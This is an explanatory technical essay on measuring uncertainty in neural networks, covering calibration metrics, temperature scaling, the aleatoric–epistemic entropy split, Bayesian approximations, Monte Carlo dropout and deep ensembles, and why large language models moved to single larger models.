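# Why deep ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty methods gave way to token probabilities and stated confidence in large language models

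## Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Someone who asks a large language model a question has to decide whether to trust the answer, and the model's average accuracy is only part of what they need to know. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, and the other is equally confident in all its answers, the first is much more useful. Uncertainty quantification is the field that tries to indicate how much to trust each prediction, usually by attaching a number to it.

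Before large language models, researchers mostly estimated a neural network's confidence by comparing several plausible versions of it. Bayesian neural networks average over a probability distribution on the network's weights, Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random units switched off, and deep ensembles pool networks trained separately from different random starts. Researchers treated a prediction as uncertain when the versions disagreed. Users of the largest language models have only one network, so they judge its confidence by the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, the confidence it states in words, or whether it gives the same answer twice. Developers publish little that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and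 safety results but no measurement of whether confidence matches correctness.

### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. These probabilities form a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, in this case each possible next token. The software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

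The network acquires its weights in stages. In pretraining, the training algorithm adjusts the weights on a huge collection of text to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but has had no particular training in answering requests. All later training is called post-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes its two classic steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers that people wrote, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict people's rankings of answers and its scores are used to train the language model. Türkoğlu quotes 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation for pretraining GPT-3, against 4.9 for the supervised step and 60 for the reinforcement learning. Making a second post-trained version of a base model therefore takes far less computation than pretraining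 another base model.

An adapter is cheaper again. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later Bayesian variant, a layer with frozen weight matrix θ₀ and input x computes

y = θ₀x + θ_Bθ_A x

where θ_A maps the input down to r numbers and θ_B maps those back up. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the frozen part has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter 65,536. After training, an engineer can add the product θ_Bθ_A into θ₀, so the adapted model costs no more to run than the original. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, gives a 10,000-fold reduction in the number of weights to train.

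### Calibration and how to score it

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Formally, let c be the confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration requires Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that c takes. This is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

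The most common summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is the mean of (c − Y)². Log loss is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. Pretraining also minimises log loss, applied to the next token. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

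Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A assigns 0.9 confidence to five answers, all correct, and 0.5 to the other five, two of which are correct. Model B assigns 0.7 to all ten answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.50 |

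Lower is better in the first three rows and higher is better in the last. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since its AUROC of 0.50 is the same as chance. Model A is off by 0.10 in both its bins, yet checking only its low-confidence answers would catch all three mistakes. Model B still looks better on ECE alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies an old point from forecasting to language models, that a constant forecast equal to average accuracy always satisfies the definition of calibration.

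The Brier score avoids this problem because it measures both calibration and discrimination. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score equals a reliability term (the squared calibration gap) minus a resolution term (how far accuracy in each bin departs from the overall average) plus a base-rate term that no choice of confidence can change. Model A's score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.13, and Model B's is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21.

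The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer is right with probability p, reporting c gives an expected Brier score of p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². The derivative with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at c = p. Some plausible scores, such as the absolute error |c − Y|, are not proper, because someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

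Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the bins are drawn. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and whether they have equal widths or hold equal numbers of predictions, can change which method scores best. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score is good, and is best read alongside a proper score or an AUROC.

Poor calibration is often easy to correct, however. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the image classifiers of its day were more accurate than earlier ones but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. The paper suggests, without claiming to prove it, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples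 correctly, further training can lower the loss only by raising the network's confidence.

The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. Logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. T is chosen to minimise log loss on held-out labelled data. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. For the 110-layer network, this one parameter reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with a full matrix of parameters, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

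Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test of binary forecasts that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. They also identify a case in which it backfires. If the held-out set is so small that the model makes no mistakes on it, the fitted temperature goes to zero and every confidence goes to 100%. (The temperature setting on a chatbot is the same operation with a different purpose: users adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied.)

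Temperature scaling cannot add information. With two possible answers, it does not change how predictions rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. If a model is equally confident on questions it can answer and questions it cannot, it will remain so at any temperature.

### Two reasons to be unsure

The constant forecast has a counterpart in language modelling. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, consider a model that ignores the text so far and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. This model is fully calibrated, but its predictions are almost uninformative. They show that the log loss of any calibrated model splits exactly into two parts. One is the entropy of the next token given the context, which would remain even for a perfect predictor. The other is the information about the next token that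 the context carries but the model does not use.

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the outcome itself and remains no matter how much the model learns. The standard example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies to language models, is the flip of a fair coin, where no amount of training data or context can improve on a forecast of 50%. The second part, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. A model's uncertainty about the year a minor treaty took effect is epistemic, because the year is a settled fact.

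The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. For Lin and colleagues, the response to an ambiguous request is to ask a clarifying question, and the response to not knowing a fact is to look it up or hand the question to someone else. A confidence of 50% alone does not show which response is appropriate.

### Splitting the entropy

Measuring the epistemic part directly would require the true distribution, which nobody has. The older methods estimate it from disagreement. Take S versions of a model, or members, with predictive distributions q₁, …, q_S for the same input, and let q̄ be their average, the pooled prediction. The entropy H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), summed over the outcomes y, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin has log 2 = 0.693 nats. Because q̄ is an average of the members,

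H(q̄) = −Σ_y q̄(y) log q̄(y) = −(1/S) Σ_s Σ_y q_s(y) log q̄(y)

Now write log q̄(y) as log q_s(y) − log[q_s(y)/q̄(y)]. The first piece yields each member's own entropy, and the second its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pool, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical:

H(q̄) = (1/S) Σ_s H(q_s) + (1/S) Σ_s KL(q_s ‖ q̄)

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average entropy of its members' predictions plus a term that measures how much those predictions disagree. Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

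For example, suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two possible outcomes. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the pooled prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is 0.325 nats, so the remaining 0.368 comes from their disagreement. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is zero, but the pooled prediction and its entropy are the same, so someone who saw only the pooled prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

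Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) named the disagreement term BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Active learning means choosing which examples to have labelled by how much the model is expected to learn from them. The natural criterion is the expected drop in uncertainty about the model's parameters once the label is known. Computing that drop directly requires updating the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data, for every candidate example and every label it might have. Houlsby and colleagues observed that the expected drop equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can be computed from the predictions, as pooled entropy minus mean member entropy, with no extra updates. They also explained that pooled entropy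 alone is a poor guide because it keeps selecting examples whose labels are close to coin flips, from which the model learns little.

One reason not to take the split too literally is that zero disagreement does not establish that the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. If two members both predict (0.5, 0.5), the outcome may be as random as a coin flip, or neither member may have learned to predict it. If both predict (0.9, 0.1) and the second outcome occurs, both were wrong even though their disagreement was zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the general point that any ignorance the members share is counted in the mean member entropy, as if it were noise.

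Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that with finite data BALD only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove. They found that this estimate could be far off even in models simple enough for exact calculation. BALD still chose better training examples than pooled entropy did in their experiments, perhaps because it tracks what the model will learn from the next few labels, which is nearly all that active learning requires.

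Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes also has a problem. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), Young constructs an example with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are coin flips. In the second, every label equals the same hidden bit, and data from the first region carry no information about it. The epistemic uncertainty about a label in the second region is log 2, which is all of the uncertainty there. More training data from the first region never reduces it, but one labelled example from the second removes it. Whether data can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on where the data come from. This seems to be a reason to state the source of the data when calling an uncertainty reducible, more than a reason to drop the distinction between the two kinds.

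A more basic obstacle for language models is that separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires several models' predictions for the same input. A deployed language model is one set of weights, so S = 1 and the disagreement is zero. As Lin and colleagues note, the formula then counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty from facts it never learned.

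## How Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles measure uncertainty

A single network offers no disagreement to measure, so the older methods start by producing several. The Bayesian way of doing so begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over the network's weights w that the researcher picks before training, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

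p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The prediction for a new input x then averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) likens this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Ordinary training keeps only one of them. With a Gaussian prior, −log p(w) is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the "weight decay" penalty that engineers commonly add to the loss. A conventionally trained network is therefore at or near a peak of the posterior, known as a maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, and its single prediction does not show how wide that peak is or whether there are others.

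Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a deep network. The posterior's denominator, p(D), is an integral of p(D|w)p(w) over all the weights, and this integral has no closed form because the network is non-linear. Brute force is also impractical, because trying ten values for each of just 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and modern networks have millions of weights or more. The numerator, p(D|w)p(w), is much easier to compute, taking one pass over the training data for any particular w. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that some sampling algorithms don't need p(D), because they only require a function proportional to the posterior.

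All the methods below replace the integral with an average over K networks, (1/K) Σ p(y|x, w_k), and use the K predictions to compute the entropy split described earlier. They differ in how they choose the networks.

### Four approximations to the posterior

**The Laplace approximation**, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, puts a Gaussian around the network that training has already found. Let L(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w) be the training loss and ŵ its minimum. The slope at ŵ is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives

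L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Exponentiating −L turns this into a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. With a single weight and a curvature of 4, the standard deviation is 0.5. A curvature of 100 would mean that the data pin the weight down more tightly, and the standard deviation would be 0.1.

The method adds no computation to training, and afterwards it takes only a few epochs, or passes over the training data, according to *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024). The difficulty is the size of the Hessian H, which has 10¹² entries for a network with a million weights, so users approximate it. MacKay kept only the diagonal, as *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) recounts.

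Another problem is the quality of the samples. In *Bayesian deep learning*, an August 2026 lecture for doctoral students, Hauberg showed that the approximation works tolerably on very small networks but that its samples make poor predictions on anything larger. One cause is that the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, which a covariance matrix cannot have. The standard fix is to use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the term that causes the negative curvature, but the samples remain poor. Most users therefore treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain and fix the rest. Hauberg called the results "hit-or-miss".

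**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo**, which Radford Neal brought to neural networks in the 1990s, draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is L(w), so that the valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum v for the particle from a Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient of L over the whole training set.
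3. Compare the total energy, L(w) + ½|v|², at the start and the end. Exact motion would conserve it, so any change ΔE comes from numerical error.
4. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE)), and otherwise stay at the old one.

The momentum carries the particle far between samples, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for the numerical error, so a long enough run produces samples from the true posterior, which no other method described here does.

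In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) showed how much computation it takes to sample the posterior. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Each iteration took 70,248 gradient steps, and each step used all 40,960 images. They ran three chains of 290 iterations, which adds up to about 61 million passes over the data, compared with a few hundred in conventional training. They offered this as a way to study the posterior and said explicitly that it was not a practical method.

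The resulting average was more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks and had a better log loss, although it did badly on corrupted images. It also illustrates why averaging helps. On some test images, the chain moved between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and others that gave it one near 0. The average was well calibrated even though almost every sampled network was probably overconfident.

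Related methods that need less computation, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, compute each gradient on a small batch of data and add noise to it. They generally leave out the accept-or-reject step, so their samples are biased with realistic step sizes.

**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher chooses a simple family of distributions q(w|θ), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its parameters θ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence expands to

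KL[q(w|θ) ‖ p(w|D)] = KL[q(w|θ) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)] + log p(D)

The intractable log p(D) does not depend on θ, so dropping it leaves the minimum where it was. The remaining two terms are the objective of Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm that Blundell and colleagues introduced:

F(D, θ) = KL[q(w|θ) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)]

The first term penalizes departing from the prior, and the second rewards fitting the data. Suppose the prior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight's distribution stays equal to the prior, the penalty is zero. Changing it to a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3 nats, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the log-likelihood of the training data by more than that. Weights that the data barely constrain therefore stay uncertain.

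At each training step the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets w = μ + σε, runs the network with those weights, and sends the gradients back to μ and σ. It computes σ as log(1 + exp ρ) to keep it positive. Because all the randomness is in ε, ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradients. The network needs two numbers per weight instead of one, and in tests on handwritten digits it performed about as well as a network trained with dropout. The method's main weakness is that q, a set of independent Gaussians, ignores correlations between weights and can cover at most one peak of the posterior.

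**SWAG**, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, is Maddox and colleagues' proposal for getting a Gaussian almost free from the path that training takes. After the network has reached a good solution, training continues at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep wandering around the valley. The algorithm records them about once an epoch. Their average, w̄, becomes the mean of the Gaussian. The covariance combines the variance of each weight, Σ, with a matrix A whose columns are the last R recorded deviations from the running average. Drawing a network then takes two vectors of standard Gaussian noise, z₁ and z₂:

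w = w̄ + (1/√2) Σ^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(R − 1))) A z₂

The second noise term lets weights vary together in the directions in which training moved them. Training covers only a tiny part of the weight space, so the authors expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions.

On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG run reached a log loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three conventionally trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG came close to the five-network ensemble with a fifth of the training, but it needed more computation at prediction time because it averaged the outputs of 30 sampled networks. An ensemble of three SWAG models reached 0.618, better than the single run and both ensembles, which suggests that exploring around one solution and finding several solutions provide different information.

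### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, the software randomly switches off some units for each example, so the network cannot rely on any one unit. For prediction, engineers normally switch all units back on and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on during prediction. The user runs the same input through the network K times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time, then takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and uses their variation to measure uncertainty. For numerical predictions, the total variance is the sample variance of the K outputs plus a constant for noise in the data.

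One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the range of the training data, a network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted an absurd value. Monte Carlo dropout also gave absurd predictions there, but with wide uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani also claimed that this procedure is variational inference. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a column of the next weight matrix to zero, so a dropout network implicitly defines a distribution over weights, W = M diag(z), where M is the trained matrix and each entry of z is randomly 0 or 1. They use this distribution as q to approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places probabilities directly on functions. When they approximate the expected log-likelihood with one random draw per example, and the divergence from the prior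 with a weighted sum of squares, the variational objective becomes the usual dropout loss with weight decay. On this account, networks already trained with dropout had been trained by approximate Bayesian inference.

The weak point of the argument is the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the rate without reference to the data. Suppose an output is w times h, and dropout keeps the unit h with probability 0.9. The variance of the output is then 0.09w²h². Training on a hundred times more data might leave w unchanged but make its value far more certain, yet the dropout variance would stay the same. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*,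 make the same objection, noting that Monte Carlo dropout does not converge to a single model even when the true posterior does. Concrete dropout, a later variant of Monte Carlo dropout, partly answers the objection by learning the rates during training.

The variation may still be useful, but the derivation is a poor reason to trust it, so the evidence for the method has to come from how well it performs in tests.

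### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed an alternative: train M copies of the same network (M = 5 by default) and average their predicted probabilities. Each copy starts from different random weights, is trained on the examples in a different random order, and minimises a proper scoring rule such as log loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also included adversarial training, which adds slightly altered examples designed to raise the loss, but found it inessential.

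Each network in a deep ensemble is trained on the whole dataset. Older ensemble methods trained each member on a random resample of the data to make the members differ, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in these experiments it made results worse. A neural network's loss has many separate minima, so random initial weights and data order make the networks differ enough.

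For numerical predictions, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ²_m. The pooled variance is

(1/M) Σ σ²_m + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

or the average noise the members predict plus the variance of their means, the counterpart of the entropy split for classification. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the pooled prediction is 12 with variance 1 + 4 = 5.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Log loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789, so going from five networks to ten helped much less than going from one to five. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were then shown letters. Adding members to an ensemble raised its uncertainty about the letters much faster than adding the same number of passes did with dropout. The ensemble members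 agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so measuring their disagreement misses this shared error.

The ensemble was not better on every measure. On a small dataset on buildings' energy use, it had a better log loss than Monte Carlo dropout (1.38 against 1.99) but a larger typical error (2.09 against 1.66). The paper attributes results like this to training on log loss, which improves the uncertainty estimates but makes the predicted mean somewhat less accurate.

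### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian networks, relying on a distinction Thomas Minka drew in 2000. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the family is true, and averages only because there is not yet enough data to tell which. Other ensembles combine models to make a more powerful predictor than any single member, which can help when none of the models is true. When deep ensembles later outperformed methods with "Bayesian" in their names, many researchers concluded that Bayesian deep learning did not work.

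Wilson and Izmailov think that conclusion is backwards. Each member of a deep ensemble is a MAP solution with weight decay as its prior, and as data accumulate the ensemble collapses onto one model, as a Bayesian average does. They treat the predictive integral as a numerical integration problem. If only perhaps 10 to 100 networks can be evaluated, the best ones to choose both lie in regions of high posterior mass and make different predictions from one another. Samples from a single valley of the loss are nearly redundant, but retraining from new starting weights usually finds new valleys.

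Their evidence includes a simple regression problem with a reference answer from ten Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains of 500 samples each. Adding ensemble members brought the prediction much closer to the reference, while adding samples from a single-peaked variational approximation barely helped. That approximation was also overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. On image classification, Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that ensembles were closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference than standard variational inference, and about as close as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. But none of the methods that needed less compute reproduced the reference distribution.

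The case against calling ensembles Bayesian is that they do not converge on the posterior as members are added. They converge on the distribution of solutions that training reaches from random starts, with each solution weighted equally regardless of how much posterior mass surrounds it. Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles do not converge on the posterior, but reply that neither do the Laplace approximation and Gaussian variational inference, which everyone accepts as Bayesian. They also expect an ensemble's solutions to have similar losses and to lie in similarly shaped valleys of the loss surface, which would make equal weighting about right.

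*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) derives the deep-ensemble formulas for regression from three assumptions: the noise is Gaussian, the prior is the Gaussian that matches the weight decay, and equal spikes at the members' weights replace the posterior. The last assumption has a flaw. A spike has no width, so when all the members agree at some input, the epistemic variance there is zero, even if the data leave each member's weights loosely determined. Hoffmann and Elster widen each spike into a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, which adds a positive term to the epistemic variance and requires no retraining.

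Wilson and Izmailov seem right that if ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than the methods they beat, their success is not evidence against Bayesian averaging. But calling ensembles Bayesian does not guarantee that their members will disagree strongly on the inputs they get wrong. That has to be tested empirically.

### What each method costs

The table gives the cost of K members or samples relative to one conventional network. R is the number of deviations that SWAG stores.

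| Method | Training | Weights stored | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 run | 1 copy | 1 pass |
| Laplace (diagonal) | 1 run plus a few epochs | 2 copies | K passes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Tens of thousands of epochs per sample | K copies | K passes |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1 run, slower to converge | 2 copies | K passes |
| SWAG | 1 run, sometimes extended | R + 2 copies | K passes |
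| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | 1 copy | K passes |
| Deep ensemble | K runs | K copies | K passes |

SWAG requires further computation in networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data. SWAG has to recompute those statistics for every network it samples.

Almost every method in the table needs K times the computation for each prediction (last column), including those that save on training and storage. Running the passes in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation. The main way to avoid this is to restrict the uncertainty to the last layer, so that the network runs once in full and only its final layer runs K times.

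### The comparison under distribution shift

By 2019 there were many methods and little agreement about which to use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven of them in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using data that differed increasingly from the training data. They reasoned that uncertainty estimates matter most on such data, and that temperature scaling can easily give good calibration on familiar data. The seven methods were a single network, a single network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

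For images, they trained models on clean pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. They also tested text classification, ad-click prediction and the identification of bacteria from DNA. The figures below are medians over the distorted image sets. Brier scores sum the squared errors over all categories, so they range from 0 to 2. Lower is better in every column.

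| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Ensembles had the best Brier score on both datasets, and their lead in calibration grew as the distortion became more severe. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, their calibration error was 0.053, compared with 0.109 for dropout, 0.129 for temperature scaling and 0.164 for the single network. The ensembles used ten passes per prediction, while dropout used 128. Five members were enough for most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated under moderate or heavy distortion, so the ensemble's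 extra capacity probably doesn't explain its advantage.

Temperature scaling did well on undistorted and mildly distorted images but worse on more distorted ones, because the temperature that Ovadia and colleagues fitted on clean data was wrong for blurred data. On the advertising data, where they simulated shift by replacing categories with random ones, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction (a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385).

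The results were more mixed than the paper's summary, which ranks ensembles first and dropout consistently above temperature scaling. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than a single network but had a worse Brier score, so its loss in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones outweighed its gain in calibration. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best median Brier score, but their calibration error was no better than a single network's, and dropout overtook them when the shift was severe. Variational inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet or on recurrent networks. The ranking on digits, a popular test in earlier papers, did not predict the ranking anywhere else. The last-layer methods, which need the least computation to produce K predictions, were often no better than a single network under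 shift.

Ensembles won the comparison but were still not reliable. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. In the DNA test, which mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

Still, deep ensembles were simple to run and had beaten more elaborate methods on several kinds of data, and later work treated them as the benchmark. Hoffmann and Elster called them the state of the art in 2021. In 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method could outperform them.

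### Where the methods still fit

These methods are best suited to small networks trained from scratch on scarce data. Papamarkou and colleagues list applications published between 2017 and 2023 in drug discovery, healthcare, single-cell biology, astrophysics, climate science and robotics. They also say that adoption has been slow and that researchers in much scientific work prefer Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that provides uncertainty estimates without a neural network. In a 2026 lecture, Hauberg named healthcare, autonomous systems and scientific discovery as fields where uncertainty is especially important because errors have serious consequences. These sources are good evidence that research continues, but weaker evidence that the methods are in routine use.

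*Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network's weights to recover the unknown constants of a physical equation from a few noisy measurements. The method suits this problem because the gradient over the full dataset, which takes so much computation for image classifiers, is quick to calculate when the dataset is tiny. Izmailov and colleagues also ran the method on five small regression problems, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. A single chain of 100 iterations matched or beat less computationally demanding approximations on most of them.

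Uncertainty estimates are also more useful when data are scarce. Many different networks fit a small set of measurements, so the posterior is wide and a single network's prediction leaves out much of the uncertainty. Active learning helps more when each new label requires a laboratory experiment. A researcher training a small network can also repeat the training five times, starting each ensemble member from new random weights.

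## Why one larger model replaced ensembles and dropout

Training five copies is much harder to justify for a large language model than for a small network. It means five pretraining runs, and afterwards every token of every answer needs five passes through a network instead of one. A developer with that much computation could also spend it on a single, much larger model, and developers have almost always done so. The case for the larger model has three premises:

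1. An ensemble of K members costs about K times as much to train and run as one member.
2. One larger model with the same budget predicts better than the ensemble.
3. The larger model's uncertainty estimates are as good as the ensemble's.

If all three premises hold, a larger model is the better use of compute. The premise about extra compute is true of deep ensembles, though other methods need less. The premise about prediction has held in most tests on language models, with a clear exception where training text is scarce. The premise about uncertainty has the weakest support, because its main evidence comes from image classifiers.

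### Dropout disappears from pretraining

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, and it was convenient because engineers were already training with dropout for other reasons. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces how they stopped doing so in language modelling. Dropout's inventors switched off half the units in 2012. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all language models from around 2019, used a rate of 10%, and Meta's 2023 LLaMA paper reported no dropout.

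Developers have usually trained large language models on each piece of text only once, so the models have little chance to memorise it and dropout has little overfitting to prevent. The noise from dropout still makes learning harder. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) suggested using no dropout on the first pass over the data and raising the rate with each repetition.

Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT and two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. They also did better on grammar and question answering, and marginally better on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so applying the finding to today's models is an extrapolation,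 but the finding matches what developers were already doing.

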